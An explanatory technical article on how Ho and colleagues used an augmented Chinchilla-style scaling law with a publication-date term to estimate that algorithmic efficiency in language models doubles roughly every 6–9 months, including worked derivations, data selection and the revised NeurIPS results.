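# Separating Compute from Algorithmic Progress in Language Models with Augmented Scaling Laws

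## Scaling laws and the measurement of algorithmic efficiency

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. These models have improved greatly since the early 2010s, as developers used far more computing power for training and researchers found ways to get a better model from the same computing power, through new network designs such as the transformer, better training recipes and cleaner text. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the improvement came from each. The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress, because progress should slow when computing power stops growing if that growth caused most of the improvement, but models trained with a fixed amount of computing power should keep getting better each year if most of it came from better methods.

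A new model usually combines more training compute with newer methods, so scores alone cannot show how much each helped. Separating their effects requires a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model should perform given its size and training data. Here, physical compute means the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic progress means any other change, including better data, that lets a model reach the same performance with less physical compute.

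### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and N stands for how many there are. For a standard transformer, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, approximate N as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the network's width. A transformer with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters. (This count leaves out the table that turns text into numbers, which other authors include; for large models the difference is small.)

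Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 per word. If the model trains on the text only once, D is also the size of the data set.

Physical compute, C, follows from N and D. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token while the model makes its prediction, which gives 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and over the whole of training

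C ≈ 6ND.

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 1% below and 10% above the 6ND approximation.

### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of a language model's error is its cross-entropy loss. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it as the next token, and the loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, in units called nats. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three successive places, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39.

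Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39 = 4. On average, this model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and a fixed difference in loss corresponds to a fixed ratio of perplexities. On WikiText-103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.75 for the model Gopher and 7.16 for its successor Chinchilla. The corresponding losses are 2.05 and 1.97, so reducing perplexity by about 8% reduces loss by about 0.08.

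Comparisons between Chinchilla and Gopher need care because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and may have seen some of the test articles, as Hoffmann and colleagues warn. Tokenization also affects the loss per token, so the constants in a scaling law are meaningful only for a particular vocabulary and body of text.

### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute: each doubling of one of them shrinks the loss by a constant factor, as long as the other two are not holding the model back. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

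L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor cannot determine which of several sensible words a writer will pick. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, since a transformer with N parameters falls short of the perfect predictor however well it is trained. The term B/D^β is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. These two terms sum to the reducible loss.

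The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, returns diminish quickly. Doubling N removes 21% of the size penalty, and doubling D removes 18% of the data penalty. Halving the size penalty takes nearly 8 times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes nearly 12 times the tokens.

According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why loss follows a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues give a theoretical reason for splitting the loss into three parts, but their fitted exponents are lower than the roughly 1/2 suggested by the theory they cite. It is safest to treat the formula as a regularity that has held over the range tested.

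Putting Gopher and Chinchilla into the formula gives the following.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Physical compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Irreducible loss E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size penalty A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss L | 1.993 | 1.937 |

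(These predictions are for the mixture of text on which the models trained, so they do not line up with the WikiText-103 figures above.)

Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same compute, but Chinchilla, the smaller model, has the lower predicted loss. Gopher's data penalty is almost five times its size penalty, and even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss only 0.05 lower than Gopher's. A fixed compute budget fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal allocation is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the earlier rule of Kaplan and colleagues put most of any new compute into larger models. Chinchilla, which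 tested the new rule, answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This improvement counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used here because it came mainly from dividing the same budget better.

Many developers now deliberately train well past 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises loss for a given *training* budget, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Real models therefore often deviate from this optimum, which is a good reason to keep N and D as separate terms instead of combining them into a single number for compute.

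The published constants are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted the same formula again. They traced the discrepancies to the rounding of β and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implies about 70.

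With the new constants (rounded, E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35, β = 0.37), the predicted loss for Chinchilla is about 1.97, close to the 1.94 in the table, but the reducible part shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. Two sets of constants can therefore give nearly the same total loss for a model but divide it quite differently among the terms. This is a problem for any method that infers causes from the separate terms.

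### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A drop in loss of 0.02 is easier to judge when expressed as an amount of compute. Suppose a developer doubles Chinchilla's compute by making N and D each about 1.41 times larger. With the published constants, the predicted loss falls from 1.937 to 1.912. If a new training method reaches 1.912 with Chinchilla's original compute, it achieves the same loss with half the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 2.

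The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their method is to measure how well a model with the improvement performs at compute C, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match it. The gain is C′/C. Both models should be compute-optimal, since otherwise the measured gain would include the effect of correcting a poor split of compute between model size and training data.

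Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training run. One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, which beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tasks is above 20. This is a lower bound because nobody trained the series of ordinary models needed to find the exact match. The gain also applies only to those tasks, since a calculator helps with arithmetic while 20 times more training compute would help with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues therefore call the measure a rough guide. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) generalises the definition by making the gain a function of compute, f(C), because an innovation may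 yield a larger gain at one scale than at another.

Effective compute applies the same idea to a whole field over time. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If this year's methods have a gain of 2 over last year's, then 10²¹ FLOP today gives the same performance as 2 × 10²¹ FLOP last year. The doubling time is how long algorithmic progress alone takes to double effective compute or, equivalently, to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance.

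### From retraining to regression

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports the first well-known measurement of this kind, which was for image classifiers. The baseline was AlexNet, the classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later designs, mostly from open-source code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the operations each needed. (The target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.) By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the images and half the operations per pass.

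Hernandez and Brown compared this with Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware efficiency, which would have given an 11-fold gain over the same years. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the company's announcement of the result, concluded that algorithms had yielded more than classical hardware gains in heavily funded areas of AI. This comparison leaves out growth in spending, because Moore's law describes how much computing a dollar buys, and developers were also spending many more dollars. The compute in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of that rise is physical compute. They called the estimate speculative, though, and thought 25 was probably too low, partly because the method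 does not count the advance that first makes a capability possible.

The retraining results also depend on training length and the learning-rate schedule. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training step) often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs by a factor of 2 to 4.

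Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, raised the more basic objection that estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the performance target. An old design can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, which makes newer algorithms look unimportant, but it may not reach a hard one with any amount of compute, which makes algorithms seem to explain all the progress. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%.

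Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used statistics instead of retraining models. They collected published ImageNet results, with each model's accuracy, training compute, number of training images and year, and fitted a curve in which accuracy can rise with compute, number of images and year. The fit lets them express research time as an equivalent increase in compute. If a model does as well as one a year older that used twice the compute, then that year of research was worth one doubling. They estimated that effective compute doubled every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The 16-month estimate from retraining falls within that interval, so the two studies don't really conflict. The regression assumes a constant pace of progress, and they say their data are too poor to show whether the pace changed.

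A doubling time gives the speed of algorithmic progress but not its share of the total improvement. That share is hard to define because the curve is not a straight line, so the credit each factor gets depends on which comes first. For example, better algorithms might cut the error by 10 points if they come before extra compute but by 6 points if they come after it, and neither number is more correct. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders, which would give the algorithms 8 points in this example. For most pairs of well-known image classifiers, they attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30–55% to compute, and any remainder to larger data sets. Algorithms were the larger factor in the early years (71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101), and compute was the larger factor later.

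Ho and colleagues applied this approach to text, starting from the scaling law above, to find out how much of the improvement in language models came from physical compute and how much from better algorithms.

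## How a time term turns a scaling law into a measure of progress

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law contains no date, so it predicts the same loss for a given N and D whether the model appeared in 2013 or in 2023. That works for transformers that one team trained in one way, but not for models from a decade in which methods improved. Ho and colleagues therefore let the same N and D have a greater effect in later years. The formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to image classifiers likewise has one yearly term for compute and another for data.

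### Effective parameters and effective data

Suppose a new network design lets a model with 1 billion parameters do as well as an older design with 2 billion when both are trained on the same text. The new model then has 2 billion effective parameters. Similarly, if better methods get as much out of 10 billion tokens as older methods got out of 30 billion, the effective data set is 30 billion tokens.

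Ho and colleagues assume that both quantities grow exponentially with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N · e^(g_N · (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(g_D · (Y − Y₀))

g_N and g_D are growth rates per year. If g_N = 0.10, the effective parameter count for a fixed model size grows by about 10.5% each year. Y can be fractional, so a model from the middle of 2018 has Y = 2018.5.

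The next step is to put N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D. The size penalty becomes

A / N_eff^α = (A / N^α) · e^(−α · g_N · (Y − Y₀)).

This is the old penalty multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the years pass. The product α · g_N is the rate at which the size penalty falls per year, and Ho and colleagues call it α_year. They also rename the exponent α as α_param, to keep the effect of size apart from the effect of time. The data penalty gets the same treatment, with β_data for the exponent and β_year for the yearly rate. The augmented law is then

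L = E + (A / N^α_param) · e^(−α_year · (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) · e^(−β_year · (Y − Y₀)).

With the time term, a developer can lower either penalty by using more of the corresponding resource or by training the model later, when methods are better.

### The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted

For the actual fit, Ho and colleagues rewrote the law as

L = exp[α_const − α_year · (Y − Y₀) − α_param · ln(N/N₀)] + exp[β_const − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β_data · ln(D/D₀)].

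The first exponential is still the size penalty and the second the data penalty. N₀ and D₀ are minimum values from the data set, which keep the numbers in a convenient range, and the constants α_const and β_const replace A and B. These constants differ between the three benchmarks (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the older Penn Treebank) because some texts are harder to predict than others. The other four coefficients are the same for all three, so the fit gives a single rate of progress.

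On WikiText-103 the fitted constants are 0.913 and 0.771. A model with N₀ parameters and D₀ tokens, published in the reference year, would therefore have a size penalty of e^0.913 = 2.49 and a data penalty of e^0.771 = 2.16. Its loss would be 4.65, a perplexity of about 105.

The remaining coefficients describe how quickly the penalties shrink:

| Coefficient | Estimate | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
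| α_param | 0.068 | Doubling N lowers the size penalty by 4.6% |
| α_year | 0.004 | One year lowers the size penalty by 0.4% |
| β_data | 0.040 | Doubling D lowers the data penalty by 2.7% |
| β_year | 0.036 | One year lowers the data penalty by 3.5% |

D has a slightly different meaning here than in the original scaling law. Ho and colleagues count the tokens in the data set, not the tokens the model processes. A model that goes through its text ten times therefore has the same D as one that goes through it once, but it uses ten times as much physical compute, which 6ND understates.

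Ho and colleagues also dropped the irreducible loss E, which they could not estimate well from their data. When they put it back, the doubling time rose only from 8.4 to 8.8 months. This is a weak check, because the fitted value of E for WikiText-103 was about zero, which made the formula almost the same as the one without E. It does not show how the doubling time would change if the true value were near the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for their own text.

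Both exponents are also much smaller than the 0.34 and 0.28 of the original law. One possible reason is the missing floor, E, since without it the exponents describe percentage changes in the whole loss and not just in its small reducible part. Ho and colleagues give this little weight because restoring E left the exponents nearly unchanged, though that check has the same weakness. They suspect the cause is the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and in that range scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. They warn against using the coefficients to decide how large a model to train.

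### From coefficients to doubling times

Effective parameters have doubled when e^(g_N · T_N) = 2, which gives T_N = ln 2 / g_N. Since g_N is α_year divided by α_param,

T_N = (α_param / α_year) · ln 2,

and by the same reasoning

T_D = (β_data / β_year) · ln 2.

Each doubling time is the ratio of the benefit of doubling scale to the benefit of a year of research. If doubling the data lowers the data penalty about as much as one year of research does, T_D is about one year. The reference year and the constants cancel out of this ratio. Errors in the exponents still affect the result. With β_year held fixed, estimating β_data at half its true value also halves T_D.

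Effective compute is 6 · N_eff · D_eff. Multiplying two exponentials adds their growth rates, so effective compute grows at the rate g_C = g_N + g_D. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, and therefore

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

If parameter efficiency and data efficiency each doubled every two years, effective compute would double every year.

With the estimates in the table, g_N = 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.059 per year, so T_N is about 11.8 years. For data, g_D = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 per year, and T_D is about 9.2 months. The two rates add up to 0.96 per year, which makes T_C about 8.7 months. A year of progress multiplies effective data by 2.46, effective parameters by 1.06 and effective compute by 2.6. A developer could match last year's model with about 6% fewer parameters and 59% less text.

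The fit does not establish that researchers learned to use data far better and learned almost nothing about using parameters, as these numbers imply if taken literally. When Ho and colleagues refitted the law to resampled versions of their data, a higher α_year tended to come with a lower β_year, because either one can account for much the same fall in loss over time. The data therefore constrain the combined rate better than they constrain how it divides between parameters and data. For images, Erdil and Besiroglu found the opposite split, with most progress coming from better use of compute and no clear gain in the use of data.

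### Why the published figure is 8.4 months

Ho and colleagues' headline estimate of 8.4 months is the median of 100 bootstrap rounds. In each round, they drew a new sample of the same size from their collection of models, with replacement, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all. They then fitted the law to that sample and computed T_C. The figure of 8.7 months comes from putting one set of rounded coefficients into the formula.

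Rounding alone could explain the gap, because the coefficients have three decimal places and their unrounded values could give anything from 8.4 to 9.0 months. Even without rounding, the two numbers could differ. T_C depends on ratios of coefficients that vary together from one sample to the next, so its median over many fits can differ from its value at the central estimates. The image study has a similar gap. Its point estimates give a doubling time of about 8.1 months, while Erdil and Besiroglu report a bootstrap average of 8.95.

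A later correction moved the estimate much further. For the version of the paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and fixed the errors they found. The new coefficients are α_param = 0.083, α_year = −0.001, β_data = 0.030 and β_year = 0.038. T_D falls to 6.6 months. T_N becomes negative, which would mean that newer methods use parameters slightly worse than older ones, by about 1% a year. It is more sensible to treat that as zero, so Ho and colleagues leave parameter efficiency out of their revised breakdown of progress. The formula now gives a T_C of 6.6 months, while the bootstrap median is 6.1. Rounding in the coefficients does not explain the difference, since it allows only values from 6.4 to 6.9 months.

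Correcting some entries in the data set shortened the estimated doubling time by more than a quarter, from 8.4 to 6.1 months, although this change is well within the uncertainty Ho and colleagues reported for the original estimate.

### A check using optimally allocated compute

The formula for T_C has a possible flaw. It uses only the product of effective parameters and effective data, whereas the loss depends on each of them separately. Better use of data does little for a model whose main weakness is its small size, but the product counts that improvement in full. The formula is also awkward to apply to versions of the law in which the exponents themselves change over time. Ho and colleagues therefore computed the doubling time a second way, directly from the loss:

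1. Choose a compute budget C and find the N and D that give the lowest predicted loss for that budget.
2. Do the same for a budget of 2C. The difference between the two losses is what a doubling of well-spent compute achieves.
3. Go back to the N and D from the first step, hold them fixed, and move the publication date forward until the loss has fallen by the same amount. The time this takes is the doubling time.

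For example, a compute-optimal model with a loss of 3.00 has a size penalty of 1.11 and a data penalty of 1.89 under the original coefficients. Doubling compute and dividing it optimally between N and D lowers the loss to 2.948. If N and D stay fixed instead, algorithmic progress lowers the loss to 2.948 in 8.7 months, the same time the formula gave, and to 2.929 in a year.

Over 100 bootstrap samples, this method gave Ho and colleagues a median of 8.6 months, compared with 8.4 from the formula. With the corrected data, both methods give 6.1 months.

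The close agreement follows from the compute-optimal allocation, where 1% more parameters must lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. A small gain in parameter efficiency therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as an equal percentage gain in data efficiency, so only the product of the two matters. This is still approximately true for a doubling because the exponents are so small.

The agreement does not hold for models with an unbalanced budget. Suppose the two penalties in the example swap places, so that the size penalty is 1.89 and the data penalty is 1.11, as could happen with a small model trained on a great deal of text. The loss is still 3.00, but because nearly all the progress is in data efficiency, algorithmic progress now takes about 13 months to produce the same drop in loss. Such imbalances are common. Among the models that Ho and colleagues collected, the ratio of parameters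 to tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude. The doubling time describes the value of progress to a developer who divides compute well between model size and data, and many developers of the collected models did not do so.

Both methods also start from the same fitted coefficients, so their agreement is a good reason to trust the formula for T_C but not evidence that the coefficients are right.

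### What the time term assumes

Adding the date in this way builds three assumptions into the law. One is that efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate. The law uses a single pair of yearly coefficients for the whole period from 2012 to 2023, so it can't represent a sudden jump in efficiency from a major invention such as the transformer. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred a separate efficiency level for each year, but with so few models the yearly estimates would have been very noisy.

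Small errors in a constant rate also compound over time. Over nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while 6.1 months gives about 210,000-fold. These totals differ by a factor of nearly 30, even though the two estimates are statistically compatible.

The law also assumes that a year of progress brings the same proportional gain at every scale. N_eff is N times a number that depends on the date and not on N, so a model with 10 million parameters gains the same percentage as one with 100 billion. The gain may in fact vary with scale. If a new method raised the exponent β_data by a tenth, from 0.040 to 0.044, it would be equivalent to doubling the data for a data set 1,000 times larger than D₀, and to quadrupling it for one a million times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to ordinary algorithms, where a method that handles large problems efficiently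 can lose to a cruder one on small problems because it takes more work to set up. A law with fixed exponents can only give some average of such gains over the models in the data.

Finally, the law uses publication date as a proxy for the quality of the method and has no term for a model's design or training recipe. If two teams publish on the same day with the same N and D, it predicts the same loss for both on a given benchmark, even if one used the latest transformer and the other a design from five years earlier. Such differences may average out over a few hundred models. A more serious problem is that β_year and α_year also capture anything else that lowers measured loss over the years. Cleaner training text counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used here, but a change in how researchers run the benchmarks does not, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may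 have moved towards more favourable evaluation methods. Compute budgets also rose steadily over the same period, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that this growth may drive the measured efficiency gains more than the passage of time does.

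## Fitting the law to published evaluations

To estimate the coefficients of the augmented law, Ho and colleagues needed many language models that differed in age, size and training data but had results on the same texts. Nobody had trained such a collection, so they assembled one from the literature. The doubling time they obtained depends on which models they included, which version of the formula they fitted and how they counted training data. It also changed between the first version of the study, from March 2024, and the one they presented at NeurIPS that December.

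### The language models in the data

Ho and colleagues found around 410 language models in 226 papers from 2012 to 2023, each with a perplexity on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. Most of the perplexities come from the papers, but the researchers also evaluated 25 models themselves with an open-source testing framework. They chose perplexity because many papers report it and its logarithm is the loss the scaling law predicts. The two WikiText benchmarks share the same test articles, but WikiText-103 has a far larger training set and vocabulary.

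The dataset includes the model from any paper that reported only one. If a paper reported several, the dataset includes those that used a different benchmark, had a very different number of parameters or used clearly different algorithms. For papers with ten or more models, the selection favoured those with the lowest perplexity in their category and left out minor variants. This stops a few large papers from dominating the data, but it also skews the data towards each paper's best results.

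Fitting the law requires each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. Ho and colleagues obtained all four for about 370 models. Where a paper gave no parameter count, they took it from the known model that the paper built on or from other papers, or calculated it from the number and size of the layers.

They then excluded models that used any of five techniques:

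- retrieval, where the model looks up passages in a database as it makes predictions
- a cache, which keeps recent text at hand and uses it to adjust the next prediction
- compression or pruning, which shrinks a model after training
- distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one
- neural architecture search, where a program looks for the best network design

Ho and colleagues excluded models trained with techniques such as distillation, which they expected to scale differently from the rest. This was partly because these techniques can change the best ratio of parameters to data. A distilled model also owes some of its performance to the compute that went into its teacher, and 6ND for the small model leaves that compute out. With these models excluded, the estimated rate of progress omits whatever the techniques contributed.

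About 231 models remained, spread over more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. Of these, 103 are transformers, and most of the rest are recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Results from before 2017 are sparse, so the early part of the trend is based on few models.

Models from the same paper tend to resemble each other, which can make the data look more informative than they are. One paper, on Meta's OPT models, supplied 14 models. Ho and colleagues therefore used at most three models per paper in their main fit. This removed about 50 models according to the main text, but about 35 according to an appendix. The main estimate comes from fitting ten coefficients to the roughly 200 language models that remained.

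### Choosing a version of the formula

The augmented law can take many forms. The three benchmarks might share constants or each need their own, and progress might be faster on one benchmark than on another. Progress might also act on parameters, data or both. Ho and colleagues wrote down 15 versions, which they call models 1 to 15. We call them specifications here to avoid confusion with language models.

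Ho and colleagues fitted each specification with L1 regularisation to reduce overfitting. The procedure minimises the mean squared error of the predicted losses plus a penalty of δ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty shrinks a coefficient to zero or close to it if that coefficient barely improves the predictions. They tried six values of δ, from 0 (no penalty) to 0.02, on each of 15 specifications, which gave 90 candidates.

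Ho and colleagues compared the candidate formulas using leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the data, fitted a candidate to all the others, predicted the missing model's loss and squared the error. They repeated this for every language model and averaged the results. This is a fairer test than the fit to the full data, because a formula with many coefficients can match quirks in the data used to fit it.

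The researchers chose specification 7, whose coefficients were given earlier and in which only the constants differ between benchmarks. In the March fit, for the same N, D and date, Penn Treebank's data penalty is 19% higher than WikiText-103's, and their size penalties are identical.

The table shows the average squared error of some of the specifications, each at its best value of δ.

| Specification | March 2024 | NeurIPS |
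|---|---|---|
| 7: separate constants for each benchmark | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| 8: as 7, with progress only in data | 0.0487 | 0.0467 |
| 9: as 7, with progress only in parameters | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| 10: separate constants and separate rates of progress | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| 16: no progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| 17: no progress, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |

Across all values of δ, the March squared errors for the two specifications without progress range from about 0.063 to 0.067. The error for Specification 7 is 0.0486, about a quarter lower. Publication date therefore helps predict the loss of a model left out of the fit, even when N, D and the benchmark are known.

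Adding algorithmic progress to the law reduces the typical error, the square root of the error in the table, only slightly. It falls from about 0.25 nats to 0.22, or from about 29% of perplexity to 25%. Ho and colleagues report that specification 7 explains about 91% of the variance in the losses left out of the fit. Together with the errors in the table, this implies that the law without any progress already explains about 88%. Most of the differences between these language models therefore come from their size, their data and the benchmark, and the estimate of algorithmic progress rests on the few percentage points that date adds. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the typical error for a single model is equivalent to about two years of progress, and detecting the trend requires averaging over many models.

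The comparison also doesn't show why the date helps, since anything that changed steadily over the years would improve the predictions in the same way. In the corrected data, specification 17, which omits the date but identifies which models are transformers, has an error of 0.0567, about two-fifths of the way from specification 16's error to specification 7's. The date therefore helps partly because it roughly separates transformers from the older recurrent networks. The improvement this captures is still algorithmic progress, though it came largely from one invention.

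Leave-one-out testing is also undemanding. When Ho and colleagues remove a 2019 model, the other 2019 models stay in the data, sometimes including two from the same paper. A low error shows that the law can predict left-out models within the period it covers, but it gives little evidence about years after 2023 or about how a 2023 method would have performed at the scale of 2013.

The case for specification 7 weakened between the two versions. In March only specification 10 had a lower error, and the difference was negligible. With the corrected data, ten of the other fourteen specifications do better than specification 7 at their best δ. Most of these margins are tiny, but the error of specification 10 is 10% lower. Ho and colleagues kept specification 7 because, in their view, it predicts about as well with fewer coefficients and gives one rate of progress for all three benchmarks, which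 is easier to interpret. That is a reasonable choice for a summary figure, but the better fit of specification 10 hints that the rate of progress may have differed between benchmarks. Specifications 8 and 9 predict almost equally well, although one attributes all progress to parameters and the other attributes it all to training data. This is another sign that the evaluation data are not enough to determine how progress divides between the two.

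### The doubling time in the two versions

In March 2024 the median doubling time from specification 7 was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval covers the middle 95% of the estimates from the 100 bootstrap rounds described earlier. It reflects how much the estimate varies with the sample of language models, assuming specification 7 is right.

To account for uncertainty about the formula as well, Ho and colleagues pooled the bootstrap results of the ten candidates with the lowest test errors. The median was 7.8 months and the interval 1.5 to 17.6 months. Each candidate pairs a specification with a value of δ, so a specification can enter the pool more than once. Going by the published errors, the ten candidates come from only five specifications, so the pool is less varied than its size suggests.

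For the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues corrected the data and pooled across different specifications, including each one once at its best δ. They also switched from 95% to 90% intervals in most places. The following table compares the two versions.

| Doubling time in months | March 2024 | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Specification 7, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Specification 7, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
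| Specification 7, 90% interval | not reported | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Pooled, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |
| Pooled, 90% interval | not reported | 1.7 to 22.5 |

(The main text of the NeurIPS version labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval. The abstract and an appendix both treat it as a 90% interval, and a footnote gives the wider 95% range, so 90% is almost certainly correct.)

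The change was smaller than the abstracts suggest. The first abstract gave a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months, and the later one by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The first range is for specification 7 alone and the second is for the pool, so much of the widening comes from reporting a different quantity. The uncertainty did grow for each quantity, mainly because faster rates became plausible for specification 7 and slower ones for the pool. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the authors worked, still gives 5 to 14 months in its online summary of the study.

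The later version should take precedence because it uses corrected data and its main interval accounts for uncertainty about the formula. The result is therefore best summarized as a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Compute efficiency improves about 1.5-fold a year if the doubling time is 22 months, 3-fold if it is 7.5 months, and 64-fold if it is 2 months. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates and say they report them for transparency.

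The slow end of the range matters for the claim in both abstracts that algorithms improved substantially faster than hardware. Moore's law corresponds to a doubling every 24 months, which is just outside the 90% interval for the pool but inside the 95% interval. On these data, algorithms probably improved faster than Moore's law, and about three times as fast at the median, but the evidence is weaker than it appeared in March.

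The exact ends of the 95% intervals are also unreliable, because with 100 rounds only two or three fits lie beyond each end, and a few unusual samples can move it. In the NeurIPS version, the lower end for specification 7 is 2.4 months in one place and 2.6 in another.

### Robustness checks

Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate with several changes to the fit. The table gives the median doubling time in months for each, with the interval in brackets. The March intervals are all 95%.

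| Change to specification 7 | March 2024 | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (95%: 2.4 to 14.8) |
| Add an irreducible loss | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (90%: 2.4 to 10.8) |
| Add a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (90%: 2.6 to 11.8) |
| Model the correlation within papers | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (90%: 1.5 to 9.9) |
| Use only models that trained on the benchmark's training set and not its test set | not reported | 5.7 (90%: 1.7 to 12.6) |
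| Count tokens seen, drop models with unknown epochs | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (95%: 0.9 to 22.0) |
| Count tokens seen, assume one epoch where unknown | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (95%: −7.3 to 20.2) |
| Count tokens with diminishing returns, drop unknowns | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (95%: 0.9 to 10.9) |
| Count tokens with diminishing returns, assume one epoch where unknown | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (95%: 2.4 to 16.4) |

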